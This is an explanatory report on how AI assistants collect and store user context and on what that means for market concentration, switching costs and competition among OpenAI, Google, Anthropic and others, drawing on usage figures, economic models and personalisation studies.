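# Concentration of user context in AI assistants: power, competition and risk

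## What is user context, and how does an AI assistant collect it?

An AI assistant is software that answers questions and carries out tasks in response to ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Early versions kept no information from previous conversations. Current ones store information about their users, and many can also read a user's email, files, browser tabs or phone screen.

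User context means everything an assistant can draw on about one person: stored memories, past chats, connected accounts, and information the software picks up from a device. Memory is the part that the developer stores between sessions and feeds back to the model. The concentration of user context is a concern because a few companies may end up holding most of it. That could make it harder for rivals to win users and for outsiders to check what the companies do with the material. An assistant with a detailed picture of a user might also serve someone else's interests.

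### Provided, observed and inferred data

Ruth, an imaginary tenant in Cleveland, pastes her lease into an assistant and asks how much notice she has to give. The lease and the question are provided data, because she typed or uploaded them. The assistant runs in her browser and records that she is viewing a listing for an apartment in Columbus. This record is observed data. The system combines the two and infers that Ruth is moving to Columbus. This conclusion is inferred data, and it is wrong here because she is looking for an apartment for her brother.

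Wrong inferences about users are a known weakness. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), a Google executive's launch post for the feature, gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos from a golf course. Gemini might infer that the parent loves golf, when the parent is only there because their son plays.

Companies sometimes sort data differently. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) has one heading for information the user provides and another for information Google collects during use. It lists "personalized insights" under the second heading, with chat summaries, as content that Gemini generates. California's consumer privacy act is more explicit about inferences. It treats those that a company uses to profile someone as personal information, as Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an explainer from the law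 firm ZwillGen. So Ruth's supposed move to Columbus can fall under the same rules as her lease.

The three kinds also differ in how easily Ruth could rebuild them in a rival assistant. Pasting in the lease takes a few seconds, but she can't retype a year of browsing, and she may not know what the first assistant concluded from it.

### How memory works

An assistant's memory starts with the transcript of a conversation, which the developer's servers save under the user's account. A second process then turns the transcript into short notes, either by extracting single facts or by writing a summary. One note about Ruth might read "moving to Columbus in the spring".

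Developers have changed when their assistants write these notes. ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI launched in April 2024, wrote them only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a July trip to Singapore. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that goes through many past chats and picks out context that nobody asked it to keep. OpenAI's *Dreaming* calls this process dreaming and describes a much larger version, which the technology site Thurrott dates to June 4, 2026. Anthropic's Claude used to rewrite its summary of a user's chats every 24 hours, but it now saves separate topics during the conversation, according to the company's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

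Notes become outdated, so the system also has to revise them. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Without that revision, a user back home in California who asks for takeaway food gets a list of all-night places in Singapore. Revision can also add errors. Loomba and Leong imagine someone with a gluten allergy who asks where to buy sponge cake for a friend. A system that revises too readily might infer that the allergy has gone, save that, and use it in later recommendations without the user noticing.

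The next step is retrieval. When Ruth asks for a good dentist, the software searches her stored notes and chats for anything relevant. One common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Passages on related subjects have similar numbers, so the search can connect "dentist" with a note about where Ruth lives even though they share no words. Engineers use the term retrieval-augmented generation for the general technique of looking something up and then using it to generate an answer. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT does not search the whole history for every reply, but looks for context when that is likely to improve the response. It may also use remembered details to word a web search, such as by adding a dietary preference to a query about restaurants.

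Finally, the software adds the retrieved notes to the model's input, alongside the question. The model reads them as text, and Ruth gets a list of dentists in Columbus. The input, called the context window, is limited in size, and models can overlook material in the middle of a long one, so choosing the right notes matters as much as storing them.

When memory works, the assistant's answers fit the user better. OpenAI shows how an assistant answers the same question about flash equipment for underwater photography with memory off and on. With memory off, it gives a generic shopping checklist, but with memory on, it names a particular trigger that fits the user's camera, housing and flash. OpenAI chose this example itself, but anyone who has repeatedly explained the same project to a chatbot will recognise the difference.

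None of this trains the model. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and those numbers stay the same when Ruth closes the window. Loomba and Leong compare the process to handing the model its notes again and again. The notes usually sit in ordinary storage that the company can search by user, so it can show them to Ruth, correct them or delete them. Information absorbed in training is far harder to trace to one person or remove. Notes about Ruth mostly improve the service for her, and a rival could use them if she brought them with her. Training on her chats may improve the product for everybody, but it gives her nothing she can take to a rival.

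The same conversation can both add to user context and be used to train models. On personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. Woodward writes that Gemini "doesn't train directly on your Gmail inbox or Google Photos library" and that Google trains on limited material such as prompts and responses. A response may repeat what an email said, so training could still include some inbox content, although Woodward adds that Google first filters or obfuscates personal data. A photo that a user shares with Gemini from Google Photos counts as part of the prompt. If the user's Keep Activity setting is on, Google uses the photo to improve its services, with the help of human reviewers.

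### Connectors, browsers and phones

An assistant can learn about someone faster from an email archive than from chats. It reaches the archive through a connector, a link that lets it read from or act in another service. Woodward describes standing in line at a tyre shop without knowing the tyre size for the family minivan. Gemini found the size, suggested all-weather tyres after finding road trips to Oklahoma in Google Photos, read the number plate from a picture and identified the van's trim from Gmail. Woodward calls it "a key differentiator" that Google already held this data, so the user didn't have to send it elsewhere.

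Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The operator of a service, such as a calendar, runs a small program called a server. The server publishes a list of the actions it offers, such as "find events" or "create event", with a description of the information each one needs. The assistant's software fetches this list and adds it to the model's input. When a request requires the calendar, the model produces a structured message that names an action and fills in the details. The assistant's software sends the message to the server, which carries out the action, and the result goes back into the model's input as text. One server can work with every assistant that supports MCP, so developers do not have to build a separate link for each pair of products. MCP standardises only how products connect, and does not oblige the owner of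 an email service to run a server or to offer a rival's assistant everything its own assistant gets.

Some products fetch connected data only when a question calls for it, while others also process it in advance. Google's *Configure personalization and memory* describes how Gemini Enterprise, the workplace version of Gemini, can extract insights from a worker's email, calendar and documents and build a memory from them, even when they are stored in Microsoft's Outlook and OneDrive. In ChatGPT, disconnecting an app stops future access but does not delete past conversations that used its content. Google tells Gemini users who want to remove a remembered fact to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app it came from. If they do only one, Gemini may still find the fact in the app or an old chat.

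Assistants built into browsers can access what the user is reading. With Gemini in Chrome, Google collects the address and content of the current tab and of any other tabs the user has shared, including some page content that the user can't see. Gemini Spark, a beta feature that completes tasks by itself, can work in a remote browser, where it processes the cookies that keep the user logged in to websites.

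Phones give an assistant more context. Google lists call and message logs, contacts, installed apps and screen content among the data for its mobile apps. When Gemini operates another app, to book a ride for example, it takes screenshots that can include anything visible in that app, and trained reviewers look at them if Keep Activity is on. Google always collects a general location, which it stores as an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. It keeps the phone's precise position out of the saved activity. A noise that resembles "Hey Google" can also start a recording accidentally.

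User context also includes data about people who have never used the assistant. If Ruth asks for a summary of an email from her brother, the assistant processes his data along with hers.

### What the main products keep in late 2026

ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. The June 2026 system went first to paying users in the United States, with other countries and free accounts to follow. Memory is on by default, according to *Claude vs ChatGPT vs Gemini Memory*, a comparison by MemoryPlugin, which sells a shared memory for several assistants. Users can open a memory summary and correct it, and a list of sources may appear under an answer. OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details and that the list may not show every factor behind a response.

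Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete the memories saved from it, so a user who wants to remove a fact has to delete both, plus any file or connected app that contains it. Telling ChatGPT "Don't mention this again" makes it bring the subject up less often but deletes nothing. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Turning memory off does not delete old chats, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user later turns it back on.

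Gemini can draw on past chats and on data from other Google services. Its memory of past chats was on by default when Google brought the feature to Britain, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. That default may have changed, because Google's August 2026 privacy pages list Memory among the features that rely on the user's consent under EU and UK law. By contrast, users have to turn on Personal Intelligence, which links Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search history to the assistant, and they can choose which apps to connect.

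Google expanded Personal Intelligence quickly after launching it in January 2026 for paying subscribers in the United States. By September it was available worldwide except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence*. Voice conversations with Gemini could draw on past chats and some connected apps by June, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026). In November, Personal Intelligence in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, added a link to Google Wallet, with Drive and the Gemini app due within weeks, according to Schenck's *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* (2026).

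Google's Personal Intelligence features depend on other data collection. In March 2026, all of them required Keep Activity, which saves a user's Gemini chats. Personalisation from Search data also required the account's web and app history to be on, and personalisation from Photos required face grouping, with the user's own face identified. Someone who wants this personalisation therefore has a reason to leave these settings on.

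*Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a new page that gives Gemini users their first organized view of what the system has gathered about them. The page sorts remembered details under headings such as relationships, work and interests, and lets users edit or remove them. Google officially limits it to adult subscribers in the United States, although Keverenge's outlet found it working on a free account abroad. Google deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion, and it keeps temporary chats for 72 hours. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google detaches it from the account and keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original.

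Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, both free and paying. It covers a person's work, projects, preferences and the people around them, and it carries over to Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating longer tasks, when Cowork runs in the cloud. It excludes health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Some subjects, including criminal history and immigration status, are excluded even if the user opts in. Users can read, edit or delete every remembered topic in a list. As with ChatGPT's saved memories, deleting a conversation does not remove the entries drawn from it. In Gemini, users delete a chat to stop the system from drawing on it.

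Claude's business customers used to have memory off by default until each employee turned it on, and older organisations still do. Anthropic states that memory is on by default in most organisations created on or after October 31, 2026, though employees can switch it off and the organisation's owners can disable it for everyone.

Microsoft and Meta have both promised assistants that get to know their users. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026), an essay on how companies advertise memory, quotes the head of Microsoft AI as saying in April 2025 that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are." Meta marketed its assistant that month as "built to get to know you." Gaertner contrasts these claims with OpenAI's first pitch for memory in February 2024, which only offered to save people from repeating information. The slogans show what both companies wanted to build, but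 not what Copilot or Meta AI stores by default in late 2026 or what a user can delete.

### Terms from economics and competition law

Suppose Ruth gets tired of hearing about Columbus and considers moving to a rival assistant. Her switching cost is whatever she would lose in money, time or quality by moving. If she stays with the assistant preset on her phone even though changing it is easy, that is a default effect. A choice screen is a prompt that makes her pick a product instead of receiving a preset one. If she regularly uses two or more assistants, economists call this multi-homing.

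Data portability is a user's ability, or legal right, to move her data from one service to another. Interoperability is the ability of a rival's product to work with a system, such as her phone's software, on the same technical terms as the system owner's product. A gatekeeper is a large platform company that the European Commission has designated as subject to obligations under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Foreclosure occurs when a company uses its control of an input or a channel, such as an email archive or an app store, to keep rivals from competing. Steering means guiding a user towards choices that pay the assistant's developer or its partners.

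## Is use of AI assistants concentrated in a few companies?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for most use of AI assistants. Together they had more than 84% of the world market in May 2026, according to *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), an opinion from France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence. Each company's share depends on whether researchers count people, app users or website visits, and none of these measures user context.

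### What the figures measure

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% used ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, although Pew had changed the wording of the question. Gemini came second at 24%, followed by Copilot at 17%, Meta AI at 14%, xAI's Grok at 8% and Claude at 6% (Pew Research Center, *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*). Pew asked whether people ever use each product, so these figures count occasional and heavy users equally.

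Two research firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, estimate use worldwide. Sensor Tower tracks apps, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* gives Sensor Tower's user shares for the end of May. The French regulator's 84% is the combined share of the top three. Similarweb estimates website visits, and *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026) reports its October figures.

| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
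|---|---|---|---|
| US adults who ever use it, February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% |
| Share of assistant users worldwide, end of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Share of visits to generative AI websites worldwide, October 2026 | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |

Pew's percentages overlap because one person can use several products, while the other two rows show shares of a total. Claude does better in visits than in Pew's survey partly because it grew quickly between February and October. Its users also come back often. According to Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity*, the share of monthly app users who return on a given day is slightly higher for Claude than for Gemini, and highest for ChatGPT.

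The measures differ even more for smaller products. Grok had 15.2% of the app market in figures Fortune (2026) published in February. Yet it had around 3% of web traffic in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year*, and Sensor Tower put every app outside the top three below 5% in May. One in six American adults uses Copilot, but it gets less than 2% of web traffic. Much of its use happens inside Windows and Office, which counts of website visits don't include.

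The companies' own totals are also hard to compare. Google announced in August that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). In November an OpenAI executive put ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). Weekly use is a stricter measure than monthly use, so ChatGPT's monthly total must be at least 1.2 billion. But 林 points out that Google's figure excludes the Gemini features in Gmail and Docs, as well as AI Mode in Google Search, which has more than a billion monthly users of its own. The Gmail and Docs features matter a good deal here because they work directly on people's email and files.

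### ChatGPT's shrinking lead

ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic fell from 86.6% in January 2025 to 72.9% by that October, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. By mid-2026 it was 53.7%, The Decoder reported, while Gemini's share had risen from 7.3% to 26.7% in twelve months.

Gemini's share of web traffic then fell from about 27.8% in May to 24.2% in October, while ChatGPT's recovered slightly. Claude's traffic grew fastest over the year to October, and its share rose from 2.3% to 11.5%.

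ChatGPT lost market share but did not lose users overall, because the market was growing fast. Average monthly visits to generative AI sites rose 70% to 9.5 billion in the year to May 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT's shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search*. ChatGPT added 200 million weekly users in the two months before OpenAI's November announcement.

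The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. In January 2025, ChatGPT's share of web traffic alone contributed 86.6², about 7,500. In October 2026, the top three together contributed 55.7² + 24.2² + 11.5², about 3,820. The market has become much less concentrated, but this is still more than double the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the US competition agencies' 2023 merger guidelines. The agencies normally apply that threshold to sales, for which website visits are a crude substitute.

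Preferences have moved in the same direction as traffic. YouGov asked American adults who had used generative AI in the past month which tool they preferred. Between February and July 2026, the share choosing ChatGPT fell 5.9 points to 33.7%, while Gemini's share rose 6.8 points to 18.2% and Copilot's rose 3 points to 8.2%, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers' preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT's lead*. Google and Microsoft, which make Gemini and Copilot, also run the main email and office products. Their gains fit the idea that context attracts users, but better models or more prominent buttons could also explain them.

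### How many people use several assistants

Pew's percentages for individual chatbots add up to 116, but only about half of American adults use any chatbot, so the average user uses more than two. ChatGPT's 44% and Gemini's 24% add up to 68%, so at least 18% of adults must use both, which is about three quarters of Gemini's American users.

PYMNTS, a payments and commerce publication, has interpreted its surveys in two ways. *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* covers 840 Americans who had used a dedicated AI platform. Of these, 83% had used ChatGPT and 48% Gemini, so at least 31% had used both. The article concludes that most people seem to start with one platform and stop there. A later PYMNTS article describes consumers as building a toolkit and switching between products by task. But 70% had used ChatGPT for learning and 60% had used Gemini, so at least 30%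 had used both for the same purpose.

People who visit smaller chatbot sites almost always visit ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as well, according to the OECD.AI team's *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, which covers 37 countries.

This is encouraging for competition, since someone who already has two assistants can easily move work between them. However, "ever use" includes people who only occasionally use a second assistant, and a person can chat with three assistants but connect their email to only one. The Autorité de la concurrence found that using several assistants is common among consumers and businesses and tends to limit lock-in, but that poor portability and interoperability hinder it.

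### Equal users, unequal context

Suppose 100 people use assistants A and B, and each person asks each assistant 60 questions a year. Nobody connects other data to A, so after a year it can draw on 6,000 questions. B can draw on the same number of questions plus 400,000 emails, because 40 of the people each connect an email account containing 10,000 messages. The two assistants have equal numbers of users, but B has more than 98% of the stored items.

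The 98% figure exaggerates B's advantage, because most email is receipts and newsletters. If only one email in a hundred contains useful information about the user, B has 4,000 useful emails and 6,000 questions, while A has 6,000 questions. B then holds 62.5% of the useful context. This share depends heavily on how useful an email is compared with a question, and a single question about a diagnosis may reveal more than a year of receipts.

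To do this calculation for real assistants, researchers would need to know how many people have connected which accounts, how much the assistant has stored about each person, and how much of it improves the answers. No public dataset contains this information. When OpenAI and Google announce user numbers, they do not separate people who have linked their email from people who have asked a single question.

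A company can also hold context about people who prefer a rival's assistant. EMARKETER cites a Similarweb estimate of a 95% overlap between ChatGPT's users and Google's, so many people who use ChatGPT also have a search history with Google, and often a Gmail archive. If they later turn on Gemini's personalisation, it can use years of this data from the start.

### Who owns the sources

Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, lists the products that large technology companies can tie to their assistants. Colville counts 29 for Google and 18 for Microsoft. The article accompanies the Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway*, a November 2026 report from a group that campaigns against monopolies. These are the products on the list most likely to supply user context:

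| Source of context | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Phone or computer system | Android, ChromeOS | Windows |
| Browser | Chrome | Edge |
| Email and calendar | Gmail, Calendar | Outlook, Outlook Calendar |
| Documents and files | Docs, Sheets, Slides, Drive | Word, Excel, PowerPoint, OneNote, OneDrive |
| Meetings and messages | Meet, Chat | Teams |
| Search | Search, Maps | Bing |
| Other | Photos, YouTube, Google Pay | LinkedIn, GitHub |

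In January 2026, Google's Chrome had 71.4% of browser use worldwide, its Android system had 70.4% of the market for mobile operating systems, and Google had 89.8% of search, according to StatCounter figures reported by Quartz.

Meta's strength is in social and private communication. It has built Meta AI into Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and its Ray-Ban glasses, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. It has no major email service or office suite, so it may have much more information about a user's friends than about the user's work calendar.

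The product counts are a poor guide to how much information an assistant has about a user. Gmail and Google's television software each count as one product, though an email archive contains far more about most people than a list of films. Colville's list also includes both products that share data with an assistant and products that mainly promote it. A company's assistant doesn't automatically have access to data from all the company's products, since Google's Personal Intelligence is off until a user turns it on.

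Apple owns the iPhone's software but has struggled to build an assistant of its own. Siri can already use ChatGPT, and Apple has agreed to base a new version on Google's Gemini models.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't run a major email service, phone operating system or office suite. Their assistants start with what people type or upload, and get other data through connectors to other companies' services. The user has to link the account, and the company that owns the service has to give a rival's assistant access, often while promoting its own.

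Newer companies are at less of a disadvantage when people use AI assistants at work. France's Autorité de la concurrence suggests that access to a client's internal data could make up for the data these companies lack. A law firm that buys Claude can give it the firm's own documents, which Google may never have held.

### Two readings of the same market

Claude's growth is good evidence that the market is still open. Anthropic went from 2.3% to 11.5% of web traffic in a year without owning a phone operating system or an email service, and OpenAI built the world's most popular assistant from a similar position. ICLE, a law and economics think tank, cites rapid model releases and a continuing race for the lead as signs of intense rivalry. Owning the sources of context does not appear to be enough to win, since Microsoft has Windows, Outlook and Office, yet Copilot trails ChatGPT by a wide margin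 in Pew's survey.

The other reading is that these figures mostly describe chatbots, and that the advantage of owning context will grow as people use assistants to act for them. A user can paste a lease into any chatbot, but an assistant rearranging a meeting may have to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, argues that a rival needs access to the same calendar and tools to compete. Colville expects companies that already control email, browsers and phones to have an unmatchable advantage in agents, and warns of a monopoly or oligopoly.

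The French regulator takes a view in between, that entering the market is fairly easy but expanding is much harder. A new company can build an assistant on someone else's model, but established companies can put their assistants in front of people who already use their products. PYMNTS found, for example, that 73% of AI platform users on Android had used Gemini, compared with 49% on iPhones. OpenAI and Anthropic grew despite this barrier, but they did so while the established companies were still working out their own products, and a company starting in 2027 may not get the same chance.

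Colville dates the release of easy-to-use agents from all the major companies to mid-2026, so these agents have had little time to change people's habits. Gemini's share of web traffic has fallen since then, which is some evidence against the view that the companies that own user context are taking over. But web traffic figures leave out people who use Gemini's agent on an Android phone or inside Gmail, where Google's advantage should be largest.

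## Does accumulated context make it costly to switch assistants?

It probably does for people who have built up a lot of context, but no one appears to have published measurements of the effect. The case for lock-in rests on economic theory and comparisons with older technology. The evidence on assistants themselves comes from tests of personalised models, a few short trials and some surveys. Most of it suggests a smaller effect than the boldest arguments for lock-in imply.

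### Competing for users before they are locked in

Klemperer's *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (2005) explains that switching costs come from investments that work with only one seller, such as learning to use its software. Ruth, the tenant from Cleveland, has made the same kind of investment by telling her assistant about her job and family.

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, start with a model of two identical companies, one customer and two periods. Serving the customer costs either company c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and switching companies costs the customer s. In the second period, the rival would lose money by charging less than c₂, so the company that made the first sale can charge almost c₂ + s without losing the customer. Both companies anticipate this, so they compete for the customer in the first period until the price drops to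 c₁ − s.

If each period costs $100 and switching costs $20, the customer pays $80 in the first period and $120 in the second. In this simple case, the early discount makes up for the higher price later, and the total is $200, the same as with no switching cost.

Klemperer thinks real markets seldom work this well. Customers who expect to be stuck care about future prices too, so a discount today wins fewer of them and companies have less reason to offer one. Companies also tend to concentrate on their existing customers instead of competing for each other's. In most models, switching costs therefore raise profits and make society worse off, though Klemperer admits there is little convincing evidence from real markets.

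Many people pay nothing for an assistant. A company can offer them a generous free service early on, and could later add advertising, tighten usage limits or weaken privacy. Subscribers mostly pay the same published price whether they are new or have years of saved context. When new and existing customers pay the same price, a company with many locked-in customers tends to charge more than one still trying to attract customers. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect, which makes it easier for newcomers to undercut the leader.

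Newcomers also have an easier time while many people haven't yet chosen a product. The market was still growing fast in 2026, so Claude could gain users without persuading many people to leave ChatGPT. Once most people have an assistant that knows them well, a newcomer will have to win users from its rivals, and switching costs hinder that kind of entry most.

### Learning about one user and learning from everyone

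*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models two companies whose products improve with customer data. A product is worth v + f(N) to a user, where v is its value without data and f(N) is the improvement from N earlier periods of use, up to some maximum. With across-user learning, N counts everybody's use. For example, Google Maps' traffic predictions improve for all drivers as more of them use it. With within-user learning, N counts one person's use, as with a Nest thermostat that learns which temperatures its owner likes.

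An assistant's notes about a user make it better only for that user. This within-user learning creates a switching cost that grows the longer the user stays, but it creates no network effect. Across-user learning does create a network effect, because the product gets better for each user as other people use it.

The winning company earns less from within-user learning than from across-user learning. A user who thinks ahead realises that each purchase from the leader makes her more dependent on it, so she wants a lower price in return. With across-user learning, one person's choice doesn't affect how strong the companies are, so the leader doesn't have to offer this discount.

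However, this only protects people who think ahead. In the model, shortsighted users do no better under within-user learning than under across-user learning. *Feedback loops and competitive advantage* (Hagiu, 2024) suggests that users may well be shortsighted about learning that happens "under the hood". Few people who ask a free chatbot about a lease consider how hard it will be to switch chatbots in two years.

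An assistant learns in both ways if its developer stores notes about each user and trains models on many users' chats. In Hagiu and Wright's model, this combination does produce network effects, even when the product is free. Ruth will find it hard to leave later, so she wants to start with the assistant that other people's chats will improve.

Even so, Hagiu and Wright think people often exaggerate lock-in. In *Data-enabled learning*, published by Oxera, they criticise the assumption that learning from data always creates network effects. Hagiu adds that rivals can often overcome a leader's advantage with other data or better algorithms, unless the leader's customer data are unique. He considers such data rare, but a person's chat history may be an example, since a rival can't buy it.

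In this model, forcing the leader to share its data can leave users worse off. A rival that expects the data soon has less reason to offer discounts in the meantime, and users can lose more from the smaller discounts than they gain later. This happens only when the rival's product is otherwise better, but not by enough to win without the data.

### What a switch might cost

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Ruth's context makes her assistant worth $4 a week more to her than the same assistant without it. She moves to an otherwise equally good rival that has none of her context. As the rival learns about her, the gap shrinks by $0.40 each week and closes after ten weeks. The gap averages $2 a week, so the move costs her $20 in lost value.

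If an import tool carries over 60% of the value, the gap starts at $1.60 and closes in four weeks, for a total loss of $3.20. The import removes 84% of the loss because the gap starts smaller and closes sooner. In general, the loss is the starting gap squared, divided by twice the amount the rival regains each week.

| Situation | Starting gap per week | Weeks to catch up | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
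| No import | $4.00 | 10 | $20.00 |
| Import carries 60% of the value | $1.60 | 4 | $3.20 |
| Import carries 60% of the notes but only 20% of the value | $3.20 | 8 | $12.80 |
| Same import, but the rival regains the rest at $0.10 a week | $3.20 | 32 | $51.20 |
| No import, but Ruth's new assistant already has half the value | $2.00 | 5 | $5.00 |

The result depends heavily on which 60% moves. An import could transfer most of Ruth's notes, such as her address and her taste in restaurants, but miss the few things that made the old assistant good at helping with her work. If those account for 80% of the value, she still loses $12.80.

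Ruth loses more if the part left behind is also slow to relearn. If the rival relearns it at $0.10 a week, it needs 32 weeks to catch up and she loses $51.20. She would have lost $52 without the import, which hardly helps here because it only moves things the rival would have picked up in two weeks anyway.

A $20 switching cost wouldn't protect a poor assistant for long. If a rival were better by $1 a week in other ways, Ruth would come out ahead after 20 weeks. The rival could also win her over with a $20 discount. If switching cost her $51.20, she would need almost a year to recover the loss. Offering every new user a discount of that size would be expensive.

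### The context flywheel

Some writers expect context to lock people in much more tightly. In *Protocols and Power*, a Social Science Research Council policy brief, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) describe a "context flywheel" in which each chat, uploaded file or coding session improves an assistant's results, better results attract more users, and more users bring in more data. If the data stay trapped in the product, leaving it becomes increasingly hard. They argue that companies strengthen this effect by building assistants into their office software and making memory a central feature.

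The flywheel argument combines within-user learning, which improves an assistant for one person using that person's data, and across-user learning, which improves it for everyone using many people's data. Attracting new users requires across-user learning. According to Harvard D3, a research institute, this seems harder to achieve for chatbots than it was for search engines and social media, because conversations with chatbots are so complex. The flywheel may therefore do more to keep existing users than to attract new ones.

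The brief also includes a good counterexample in Cursor, an AI code editor that went from nothing to over $100 million in annual recurring revenue in 18 months while competing with companies that held more user data.

Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, propose that dependence on an assistant's memory raises switching costs and makes markets more concentrated, but that both effects weaken if people can take their history to another provider. People forget most of what they tell an assistant, while the company behind it can keep and search everything. Users may come to rely on the assistant to remember what they decided and what usually works for them. If they leave, they lose a record they can't reconstruct, and the loss is psychological as well as practical when the record covers intimate disclosures or relationship struggles.

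Brcic (2025) goes further in *The Memory Wars* and claims that an assistant's usefulness grows more than proportionally with the depth of its memory, so doubling that depth would more than double its usefulness.

The three works offer arguments and propositions, but none measures switching costs. Brcic leaves that to future research and suggests some measures, including the time a user needs to reach the same performance on a new platform. This is the "weeks to catch up" column in Ruth's table, which nobody seems to have filled in with real data.

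### How quickly the benefit levels off

Tests of personalised language models give some idea of how an assistant's usefulness changes as it gets more context. Researchers give a model different amounts of a person's history, such as past reviews or purchases, and score how well its output suits that person. The results mostly contradict Brcic's claim.

*Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) found that using one past item gave a large improvement over using none, and that adding more gave smaller gains. *PersonaFactor* (2026) tested personalised question answering and found that performance rose quickly over the first few items and then levelled off.

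Beyond some point, more history can be useless or even harmful. *MoF* (2026) got its best results on one task with about 128 recent interactions. *Less is More* (2026) found that recommendation agents gained nothing from seeing 50 past purchases instead of 5. In *LUCid* (2026), a model scored 0.744 when it received only the relevant context and 0.603 when it also received a small number of irrelevant sessions. Its accuracy tended to fall further as the history grew to 200 sessions, though better retrieval might fix that.

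Two studies found that more history keeps helping. In *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), a method that learns which records to give less weight did best on both tasks when it used all the records. In *Personalizing Incremental Video Search with Hybrid Text and ID Embeddings* (2026), personalisation improved search rankings by 2.13% for people with 1 to 5 videos in their watch history and by 4.37% for people with 51 to 100. The second group had at least ten times as much history but only about twice the benefit, so the returns still diminished.

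Diminishing returns from data help newcomers. In Hagiu and Wright's model, a leader's extra data stop mattering once its rival also has enough that more would add little. If most of the benefit comes from the first few items, Ruth's new assistant could close most of the gap in days.

However, many of these tests measure taste, such as how someone rates products or what they will buy next. A few examples may be enough to reveal a person's taste, but an assistant has to learn each fact separately, because knowing Ruth's rent doesn't help it answer a question about her medication. A long work project can involve hundreds of such facts, and a benchmark built on ratings and purchases would miss most of their value.

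### Does memory keep people from leaving?

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) provides the best causal evidence on how memory affects people's opinion of a chatbot. In this preregistered trial by Google DeepMind, 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version kept nothing between sessions, the second received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a survey the person had filled in beforehand.

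People rated the chatbot with memory as considerably more personalised than the control, by 0.67 standard deviations, but they didn't find it detectably more useful or competent, and they didn't feel closer to it. Ratings of usefulness rose over the five days in every group, including the one whose chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. About 10% of participants dropped out, with no detectable difference between the groups.

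The dropout figure is weak evidence about real products, because the researchers paid participants $20 an hour and a $4 bonus for finishing. The memory also covered at most four short conversations, and it may matter less for relationship advice than for a long project. The researchers designed the trial to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. Still, the results are some evidence against the view that memory quickly makes people attached to an assistant. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), in which access to past chats didn't make a chatbot more appealing but did make people more likely to see it as a friend than as a tool.

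One of the trial's exploratory results does fit the flywheel. The number of personal details people shared grew faster with the memory version, so memory may help an assistant collect more context. The effect was small, and the difference in the average number of details narrowly missed statistical significance.

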